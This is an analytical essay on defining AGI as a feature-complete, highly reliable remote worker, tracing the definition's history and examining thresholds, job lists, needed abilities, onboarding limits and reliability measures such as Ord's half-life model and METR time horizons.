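# Defining AGI as a feature-complete, highly reliable remote worker, and telling that ability apart from its adoption

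## What the remote-worker definition says and where it came from

Under the remote-worker definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do nearly all the jobs people do entirely by computer, with every ability those jobs need and at least the reliability of competent people. In short, AGI would be a feature-complete, highly reliable remote worker. This working definition combines several authors' wordings, and the short phrase has no single canonical text. The writers who developed the idea described coworkers, virtual professionals and drop-in workers, and mostly left readers to assume completeness and reliability.

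The term AGI is older than the idea of an AI remote worker. In *AGI*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an early definition from a 1997 paper on international security. The paper describes systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a chess program. Others have since defined AGI by scores on tests of mental abilities, by levels of skill, and by the profit or economic growth a system produces. The remote-worker definition is based on which jobs a system could do.

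### The three parts

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. That can include proofreading but not roofing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, chose this boundary because robotics has lagged behind language and vision, so AI might take over a large share of knowledge work well before it reaches physical jobs. A definition of AGI that required physical labor would exclude a system that could run an insurer's whole back office but couldn't wash dishes.

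"Feature-complete" is a software term. A program is feature-complete when it has every function its developers planned, though it may still have faults and developers usually keep testing it. A feature-complete payroll program can calculate tax, print payslips and file the year-end forms, but it may still get the tax wrong for anyone who changed jobs in March. For a remote worker, the features are abilities and interfaces, such as reading a screen, following a video call, remembering what the client decided last month, and noticing that a brief is unclear and asking about it. Lacking one of these can prevent the worker from finishing a whole job. A bookkeeper who is excellent at accounts but can't use the bank's website won't be able to close the books.

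The payroll example also shows why reliability needs its own clause. Reliability here means how often a system does a task correctly over repeated and varied attempts, and how bad its failures are. A system could have every ability on the list and still botch one assignment in five, and an employer would not keep a person with that record. A pocket calculator has the opposite limitation, since it almost never errs but can do little besides arithmetic.

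Most writers in this tradition express the standard in words such as "acceptably" or "about as well". A commenter on *In what year will we have AGI?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, posted numerical criteria drafted by the AI model Claude 3.7. They require at least 90% success on assigned tasks, with no more supervision than an average human in the same role needs, in at least three fields of knowledge work. The draft doesn't explain the choice of 90%, which looks low for many jobs.

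### Capability, deployment and diffusion

The words "could do" in the definition matter as much as the list of jobs. Suppose an AI system could fill in almost any family's tax return as accurately as a trained preparer. The system has that capability from the first day it could do the work, even if it is still on a laboratory's server and nobody has asked it to. Deployment begins when a tax-software company puts the system into its product or an accountant's office starts using it. Diffusion is the spread of that use, say from one household in a hundred to half the country. It may take years for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as families liking their accountant or the tax office requiring a human preparer's signature.

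The remote-worker definition concerns only capability. People who argue about when AGI will come often have different stages in mind without noticing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to different definitions and targets. They also find that a good deal of it remains when everyone has the same definition and information, so careful wording will not make forecasters agree, though it does let them see which disagreements are real.

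### From the employment test to the drop-in worker

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, made the link between intelligence and jobs explicit in a 2005 paper, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* A long passage of it appears in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress toward that goal. Nilsson took sample occupations from a public listing, America's Job Bank. The sample includes paralegals, proofreaders, computer programmers and financial examiners, but also dishwashers, home health aides and a roofer's helper, so the test was much broader than remote work. Nilsson expected colleagues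 to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and responded by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of them.

The paper that introduced Nilsson's test already separated ability from adoption. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then relaxed the requirement. A footnote in *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, records the change: "we can test whether or not we have the capability to automate them." Part of Nilsson's reason was that many present jobs will vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did, so a test that waited for machines to take them over would never finish.

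Nilsson also argued for general-purpose systems that can learn, and that people can teach, to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a separate program for each occupation, though such a collection might also pass the test. Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted this as their field's practical goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), and gave IBM's Watson as an example of a system that falls short of it. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but engineers would have had to reprogram much of it to use its technology for insurance or call-center support. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new sort of task.

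The best-known wording is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Nilsson's test, this definition requires autonomy, so a system that needs a person to steer it at every step does not qualify. It also requires the system to do better work than humans, while Nilsson's test requires only acceptable work. It judges work by economic value and requires only most of it, which allows exceptions but leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. On a plain reading, it still includes physical work.

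OpenAI also meant the wording to have consequences. In the same charter, it commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a set of principles the company has since adopted, which focuses less on AGI. The charter's definition has outlasted that shift, and the RAND authors adopted a similar one in the same year.

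The restriction to computer work is clearest in the writing of Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Because that definition specifies only the AI's effect, Cotra needed a concrete system to reason about, and used a "virtual professional" that would work faster than a human and cost less. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave a plainer version, a "virtual human" who could do the range of things a worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly.

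So Cotra added remoteness, along with explicit conditions on cost and speed. The working definition above omits those two conditions because a system that does a job perfectly at ten times a person's wage still has the ability to do it. The argument for including them is that nobody would call on such a worker. Manifold's question restores them by excluding an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person at market rates, though one that is slow and very cheap might count.

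Cotra also used the remote worker as a stand-in for AI that could transform the economy. She told Filan that a virtual human seemed sufficient to do this, "if not quite necessary", and that a model with gaps, somewhat less capable than a person overall, might do it too. Later authors used the remote worker as the definition of AGI.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes Altman as saying that AGI could "do anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing", such as learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. He adds two things to the definition. The standard is whether the person who works with the system is satisfied, which is roughly how offices judge people. The job also includes the ability to learn a profession, which recalls Nilsson's teachable machine.

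The same article reports that Altman equated AGI with a "median human" who could be hired as a coworker, and that phrase drew most of the criticism. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the comparison "a bit offensive". It is also logically flawed, because the median human can't practice medicine or write good software, and Todd points out that employers fill most jobs with people who specialize in the work rather than people chosen at random. The working definition therefore compares the system with competent people in each job.

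The phrase "drop-in remote worker" comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee on where AI was heading. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would go from a tool to "something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements", with models as capable as experts working beside people as colleagues. "Drop-in" adds the requirement that an employer could hire, brief and supervise the system like any remote employee, without rebuilding the work around it. Earlier authors had asked whether a machine could do the job at all, which one can often arrange by changing the job, for instance by cutting it into small standard pieces and having a person check each.

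The essay also describes what the chatbots of 2024 still needed to become such a worker: enough context (the text a model can take in at once) to be fully briefed for a job, more time to reason before answering, and full use of a computer. This resembles a list of missing features, and it is the closest any of these texts comes to the idea of feature-completeness.

METR's definition, which came after Aschenbrenner's, reserves the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that run for months. The length of the projects matters because a system might be able to do every task in a job description and still be unable to manage a project over several months.

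### Why forecasters tie the definition to jobs

Much of the appeal of a job-based definition is that it needs no theory of intelligence. Adams and colleagues turned to Nilsson's goal because they thought the variety of human intelligence made a comprehensive, fine-grained measure practically impossible. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy had defined its target by its impact to avoid objections such as "what if it can't love?" The remote-worker definition has the same advantage, since an employer can tell whether the accounts are right without settling whether the accountant has feelings. *Beyond the Turing Test* explicitly changes the key question about AI from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job".

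Jobs are also harder to complete through shortcuts than the milestones researchers used to favor. MIRI's essay cites Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that building a successful chess machine would seem to mean reaching the core of human intellect, and the mathematician I. J. Good, who still expected something similar of a grandmaster-level program in 1976. Machines later beat the best players, but AGI did not follow. The essay's other example is Google's driverless car, which avoided the difficulty of driving in an unknown world partly because Google had mapped the roads in great detail beforehand. Such a shortcut can be enough for one task, but it is much less likely to get a system through a whole job, with its meetings, exceptions and changes of plan, and even less likely to get it through thousands of different jobs. If a system did manage all that with shortcuts, an employer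 would have little reason to care how it did so.

To test for AGI, MIRI suggests drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's license, and measuring how machines do. MIRI concedes that the comparison is a bit unfair because no single person could pass all the exams, but replies that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime for each skill, and that an AGI should learn far faster. A license exam tests whether someone may start a job, but an employer finds out afterwards whether they do it well for a year, a weakness the essay does not discuss.

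A job gives the writer of a forecasting question something definite to refer to, but Manifold's question shows that most of the rules for checking it still have to be written. The question's author had watched AI solve hard mathematics problems and explain jokes, which had once seemed to require AGI, and wanted a question that would not resolve on a technicality. The author also wanted to allow for AGI arriving without drastic changes to the world, so economic upheaval could not be the test. Aschenbrenner's remote worker seemed to strike the right balance. Even so, the author told people not to trade until the rules were clearer, and was still asking in the comments what fraction of the remote workforce should count and whether the threshold should be a median college-educated native speaker in a rich country.

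The last attraction is economic. Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person stays a tool that makes its users more productive, as other technologies have. An AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an expansion of the labor pool. Similarly, in Cotra's model, one system is trained and run as many copies, so the supply of remote workers depends on computers and electricity. This is the strongest reason to care about the threshold, and I expect most forecasters would give it first.

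AI could have important effects before it meets the remote-worker definition. Todd lists the automation of AI research as a separate milestone, partly because it could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs. A system that is excellent at science but can't plan an event might change the world while failing the definition.

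## Choosing which work and which abilities the definition covers

A drafter has to make several decisions before anyone can test a system against the phrase "nearly all the jobs people do entirely by computer." The first is whether to count tasks or jobs, because the same system could do most of the tasks in an economy and hardly any of its jobs.

### Tasks or whole jobs

Labor economists have disagreed about whether to judge automation risk by occupation or by task. Frey and Osborne asked experts to score 702 US occupations on how easily computers could take them over, and put 47% at high risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within occupations instead, the high-risk share fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries. People with the same job title do different tasks, and many of them do some that a computer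 can't.

Counting tasks is useful because a tester can set a system a task in an afternoon, and automation tends to arrive task by task. But a system able to do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job would score 90% on tasks and zero on jobs if the last tenth always needed a person. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives an example from Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare by brainstorming questions. If an AI became better at that, someone would still have to follow up on the guest's answers during the recording, which takes a sense of what listeners will be curious about, and people often can't identify the next obstacle like this until they reach it.

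Forecasts can also shift by decades depending on whether experts are asked about tasks or about labor as a whole. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for full automation of labor. Such machines should leave little for workers to do, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people interpret the two questions.

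The working definition counts jobs, which is the harder standard and the one an employer would recognize, so it needs a list of jobs. Epoch AI compares two ways of making one for the United States. Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Epoch AI had GPT-4o label the tasks in a government database of occupations, and found that only 13% of occupations had five most important tasks that could all be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman's figure is probably higher because they were asking what people could manage at home in a pandemic, when standards were looser. The two figures differ by a factor of almost three, so a definition that says "remote jobs" without choosing a list leaves its scope unclear. The safest list is jobs that people already do fully remotely, because we know that work can be done that way.

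### What share of the jobs, and how to weight them

Thresholds in use range from 10% to 99%. The argument for 10% is that AI able to take over a tenth of remote jobs would already disrupt the labor market. But a single success can be enough to meet a low threshold. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might take over cognitive work starts its timeline at 20% of tasks, and rejects 5% because a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could reach it. Automating customer support might similarly be enough to reach 10% of remote jobs.

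A threshold of half is the natural reading of "most" in OpenAI's charter. This threshold is easy to explain and hard to reach through one occupation alone, though the half that a system can do may well be the easier half. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The remaining 10% allows for jobs that are on the list by mistake or that need a human for reasons unrelated to skill.

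*AI Timelines*, a written debate between three forecasters, sets the threshold at 99% of "current fully remote jobs". This is attractive because a system would fail if it lacked an ability needed for even one job in fifty. The drawback is that a handful of rare occupations determines the result, and telling 98% from 99% would take tests in hundreds of them. The debaters also disagreed despite the precise threshold, with median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until a system meets it.

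Some definitions don't give a number for how much work the AI must be able to do. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, requires AI as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A reader objected that this phrase is useless without a figure, comparing it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. Aschenbrenner's version has the same weakness. It says "basically all cognitive jobs", as quoted in the forecasting question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, one participant allows no exceptions, and calls an AI narrow if there is some computer task that a typical human can do and it can't. That rule is clear, but an AI that could do thousands of jobs would fail it if it couldn't do one odd task.

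90% is the most practical threshold for a definition that says "nearly all". A drafter can get much of the benefit of a 99% threshold by also requiring that no single missing ability explain the failures. For example, a system that can do 90% of jobs isn't feature-complete if every job it can't do involves phone calls.

The percentage also depends on how jobs are weighted. Suppose a system could do every software engineering job and no writing job. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has around 1.7 million software engineers, with a median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs paying about $70,000. Across these two occupations, the system would cover 83% of the workers, 90% of the pay and 50% of the job types.

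Weighting by pay, as Davidson does, ties the threshold to economic effect, which interests many forecasters. It also makes the definition easiest to meet through the work AI companies have the most reason to focus on. Headcount shows how many people's jobs a system could do, and statistics offices publish it, but a few huge occupations can make up much of the total. Counting job types comes closest to testing generality, but the result depends on how finely an agency divides occupations. Requiring 90% on both headcount and job types takes little extra effort and blocks the obvious ways of meeting the definition on a technicality.

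### The jobs of which year

ParrotRobot (2025), in the LessWrong thread *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, raises a problem with all of these percentages. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines have since taken over most of that work. By the wording of OpenAI's charter, those machines came to outperform humans at most of the valuable work of that earlier economy, but nobody called them AGI.

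The fraction of work that machines can do may fall even if the machines stay equally capable, because the denominator is the work people currently do. In a hypothetical village of 100 workers, 60 farm, and machines arrive that can do the work of 57 of them, or 57% of the village's work. A century later, 3 people farm and 97 teach, nurse or keep accounts. The same machines now cover almost none of what people do, because people moved to work that machines couldn't do. In the United States, farming is now 1–2% of the economy, according to Epoch AI.

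ParrotRobot would therefore measure after the economy has adjusted, counting AI as AGI if it can still do more than half of the valuable work that exists then. Another commenter, robo, prefers to weight work by its value today. Robo argues that someone in 1800 who learned that mechanized farming, like top hats, is a tiny share of the 2025 economy might conclude that neither invention mattered. Robo also worries that if remote-worker AI cost next to nothing and people earned their living from manual work, an adjusted measure might not reflect the change. ParrotRobot replies that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, since it still couldn't do most of what they did all day. ParrotRobot adds that with a fixed list of work, fifty years of ordinary software could eventually meet the definition without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

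Most forecasters side with robo in practice. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and *AI Timelines* refers to the remote jobs that existed when it was written. The main benefit of fixing the date is that the target doesn't get harder as AI improves. This already matters on freelance sites, where a client with a small job may try a chatbot before paying anyone. The jobs still posted there are increasingly the ones chatbots failed at, so a test drawn from each year's new postings could show no progress however much the systems improved.

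A reference year doesn't solve the farming problem. The machines still score 57% on the village's original job list, enough to pass a 50% threshold. They fail if the test counts job types, because they cover only one of dozens, and this better explains why nobody called them AGI. A fixed list also misses work that doesn't exist yet. Davidson concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. A system built around the jobs of 2026 might be unable to do a job that appears in 2030, even though a competent person could train for it. The drafter can cover this by adding a few jobs newer than the reference year to the test and giving the system the training a human would get. This restores Nilsson's requirement that the machine be teachable.

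### A checklist for "feature-complete"

The best-known list of interfaces comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He avoids the term AGI and describes "powerful AI" that has every interface available to a human working virtually: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, "asking for clarification as necessary". He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

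Much of the rest of the definition goes far beyond a remote worker. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A definition based on a remote worker can use the same list of interfaces without these requirements. It also needs to cover memory and social skills, because an employee with a screen and a microphone still has to remember things and get along with people.

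| Ability | What the job needs | How its absence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, images, audio and video | Taking in whatever the client sends | A voicemail or a photographed receipt goes unread |
| Computer use | Working ordinary software and websites with a normal login | Someone has to export the file first |
| Calls and meetings | Listening, speaking and following up live | A colleague attends and writes notes for the system |
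| Memory over months | Recalling decisions and the reasons for them | The client explains the same exception every quarter |
| Learning on the job | Doing better work in month six than in week one | The same correction keeps coming back |
| Colleagues and clients | Chasing, negotiating, keeping confidences, knowing who decides | A manager relays every message |
| Asking for help | Noticing an unclear brief or a decision that belongs to someone else | The system guesses, or stops |

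The criteria that Claude 3.7 drafted for Manifold's question include most of these, as well as the ability to adapt to a company's terminology and culture using limited documents such as a handbook.

Computer use needs its own row because it can lag far behind other abilities. In February 2026, an Epoch AI writer asked agents to publish a finished article, which takes a person about two hours of copying and formatting. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to copy the text out of Google Docs. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes. Both agents had trouble even though their companies' models could write a passable paragraph about almost anything.

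The last row is easy to score backwards, because a test that counts every question as a failure rewards guessing. A system that asks which of two budgets to use is doing what a good employee would do. A question should count against the system only if a competent person would already know the answer or the system has already asked it.

### Whether learning on the job is the missing feature

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the ability to improve with practice matters more than the other items on such a list. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A model may start out better than the average person, he says, but it doesn't improve from there. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student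 away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. That student then has to play Charlie Parker from the notes.

The models did learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, their next suggestions improved, but they lost that understanding when the session ended. So he still hires a human to do the transcripts. He would consider the feature achieved when an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as deeply as a human editor would.

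Companies train a model and then freeze it for release. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the result: whatever current models do, they do "in their first hour on the job". A frozen model can use what it learns later only if that information is in its input text, or in notes and tools that the surrounding software keeps. Developers can update the model itself after release, but simple methods often damage its existing abilities.

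Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate those tasks within five years, which would make learning on the job less important. Patel answers that his editors became good by noticing many small things, and that nobody could have built a training exercise for each one. The researchers' argument seems right about professional skills such as bookkeeping, which a company can teach a model before release. But it seems wrong about knowledge of individual clients, since a company can't train a model in advance on what a particular customer decided last month.

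*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the simpler solution of memory files and notes. Models used to bring up irrelevant notes in conversations, but newer ones do this less, and the essay expects the approach to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Patel had doubted that a written summary could capture this kind of knowledge. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimization it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

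Evidence from 2026 increasingly supports the view that models can learn from practice by taking notes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models showed little sign of learning when they played an obscure game up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Leading models have also beaten the median human player on average since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

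A high score and an improving score are separate findings, so *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures a model's starting ability separately from its improvement, then checks whether the improvement survives a change in the environment. Ten playthroughs would also take an experienced person only 20 to 40 hours, so the game tests about a working week of practice, while Patel's standard is six months. As of December 2026, the checklist can fairly list learning on the job as existing in a weak form, but a definition that includes this ability has to specify the period over which it is tested.

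### Which people, and how much help

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Published definitions set the human standard anywhere from the median person, in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, through a "well-educated adult", to the AI Futures Project's top experts. The expert standard suits someone forecasting AI's effect on science, where a small number of researchers make many of the important discoveries. It is too strict for a remote worker, since most people who now hold those jobs would fail it. The working definition already uses competent people as its standard instead of the median person, meaning roughly those an employer would keep on after a trial period.

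Any worker needs some onboarding, and definitions differ greatly in how much they allow. One proposal is to give the system the oversight and context that a human contractor would get, such as a brief, the relevant documents, logins, someone to answer questions and a review of the finished work. Davidson's report allows much more. In it, AI can "readily" do a task if organizations would profit from adapting their workflows to it and could finish adapting them within a year by making it a priority. A system could meet that standard and still be nothing like a drop-in worker. The contractor's allowance is better here because we can check it by giving a person the same materials and seeing whether they could start.

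The definition also needs to limit supervision, because a client would not rehire a contractor who needed so much correction that the client ended up doing the job. When the Epoch AI writer had Claude draft an article, he gave it two rounds of feedback with around forty comments, then decided it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch.

The system should also include the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, since a bare model can't open a spreadsheet and an employer would be hiring the two together. The scaffold's settings can also change what a model seems able to do, so a claim about a model's ability is incomplete without them. In Epoch AI's board-game test, the scaffold condenses the record of play when it gets too long. Condensing it earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9.

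The definition still has to limit the scaffold. If engineers write a new scaffold for every occupation, the system has the same weakness as IBM's Watson. Davidson accepts either one general AI or many narrow ones working together, while the forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria Manifold summarizes, requires a unified system. An employer has no reason to care how many models the system uses, so the definition should instead require that the same models and scaffold can start a different job with only the onboarding a contractor would get.

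The forecasting company FutureSearch uses a definition that requires AI to beat humans on quality, speed and cost for most purely cognitive labor. That is a good description of when employers would want to switch to AI. A definition of ability should include speed wherever the job has deadlines, because a system that needs three weeks to run a weekly payroll can't do that job. It can leave out price, as long as anyone reporting a result states the price.

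### Leaving out physical work

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* requires a machine that can act on the physical world through a body. Metaculus's criteria include assembling a model car from its included instructions, a condition that Manifold's question drops. Both requirements reflect the objection that a test limited to remote work leaves out most of what people do. By Epoch AI's count, people can do only 34% of job tasks remotely, so a system could pass such a test without being able to do the other two-thirds.

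One reply is that human remote workers can't do physical work at the office either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. They get physical tasks done by directing people and machines, and Amodei expects powerful AI to do the same with robots and laboratory equipment.

The economic reply is that automating remote work would have enormous effects even if robots never improved. Epoch AI models total output Y from remote work R and other work N:

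Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A stands for technology, α is the weight of remote work, and ρ determines how easily remote and physical work can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures that ease. With a pessimistic σ of 0.5 and α at 34%, even unlimited remote work raises output only about 1.5 times, because physical work limits the total. If half of the displaced remote workers then take physical jobs, output roughly doubles. With σ at 10 and 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, output grows more than tenfold.

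Epoch AI favors the higher figures, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working from home. But those people mostly kept doing their existing jobs, so this is better evidence that those jobs could be done remotely than that extra computer work can replace a nurse or a roofer. Epoch AI also notes that official figures may have missed a fall in quality.

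Neither reply shows that a remote-only system is fully general, but they show that the narrower threshold is worth defining. Any verdict on whether a system meets it should include the word "remote".

### A remote bookkeeper

Suppose a small firm tries out an AI system in its remote bookkeeper's job. The system knows accounting, handles files and writes good emails. It can't join a live call, it is unreliable on unfamiliar websites, and it starts each session with only a page of notes. Several of the duties below come from Patel's description of doing a small business's taxes from start to finish.

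| Duty | What the incomplete system does |
| --- | --- |
| Record and categorize transactions | Does it |
| Download statements from the bank's website | Hands it back: computer use |
| Match the statements against the ledger | Does it, once someone supplies the file |
| Track down receipts on suppliers' websites | Hands it back: computer use |
| Email suppliers for missing invoices | Does it |
| Decide which purchases are business expenses | Does it, and asks the owner about unclear ones |
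| Apply exceptions the owner agreed to months ago | Hands it back: memory |
| Calculate pay and prepare payslips | Does it |
| Go through the month's figures with the owner on a call | Hands it back: calls and meetings |
| Answer the outside accountant's written questions | Does it |
| Fill in the tax forms | Does it |
| Submit the forms on the tax office's website | Hands it back: computer use |
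| Adjust the routine for a customer who always pays late | Hands it back: learning on the job |

The system does seven of the thirteen duties. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, describes a standard measure of automatability, the percentage of an occupation's core tasks that technology can automate. If all thirteen duties are core tasks, this bookkeeper's job scores 54. The study calls the official estimates for four tax-related occupations "strikingly high", but every firm could still need a person even when the score is high.

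Fixing computer use would let the system do three more duties and raise the score to 77, but the firm would still need someone to handle the call, the old exceptions and the late payer. Better learning also adds a duty, because a system that learns from many clients has to keep what it knows about one firm's finances from the others. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises this problem for an AI apprentice accountant.

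The owner might well buy the system anyway and pay a person for a few hours a month to do the work it leaves undone. Under the remote-worker definition, that person still has the bookkeeping job.

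## Setting the reliability requirement

Self-driving cars had most of the abilities they needed years before anyone could rely on them. In February 2019, Elon Musk said on a podcast from the investment firm ARK Invest that Tesla's cars would be "feature complete" for full self-driving that year. He meant that a car could find its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination without anyone intervening. He warned that someone would still need to watch the car, and guessed that people might be able to sleep on the way by the end of 2020. Tesla began giving a test version to a small group of customers in October 2020. In 2024, it was still selling the software with "Supervised" in its name.

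Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay to Patel in October 2025. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy thought a product was close after a friend at the company that is now Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto that went perfectly. He calls the work since then a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. Karpathy thinks the Tesla team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

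Patel raised the usual objection that driving is a special case because crashes do so much harm. He said a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy replied that serious software is held to the same standard, since one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He exempted casual programming, where a mistake does little harm. Many remote jobs include both kinds of work, so the number of nines a system needs can vary within one job.

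### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing the task correctly is

P = p^n

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Someone who watched each system do twenty steps would probably see no difference between them.

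This formula needs a number of steps, and nobody can say how many steps there are in closing a month's books. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that a system has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays. The half-life, T50, is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and for a task of length t the success rate is

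S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If a system has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task a system can do at a required success rate q, we set S(t) equal to q and solve for t:

T_q = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The last column of this table applies the formula to a system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

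| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes |

A system reported in headlines to complete "week-long tasks" could therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour.

The model also fits Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work. Beyond 99%, each further nine makes the horizon ten times shorter, and it takes 3.3 doublings to recover the lost length. Ord wrote when horizons were doubling every seven months, so he estimated that each nine would take about two years. With the four-month doubling reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), each nine would take about 13 months.

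### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's evidence came from METR, whose time horizons are the best-known measurements of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI, with a scaffold, six times on each task. It fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

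A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people timed are new to the project, so the horizon corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

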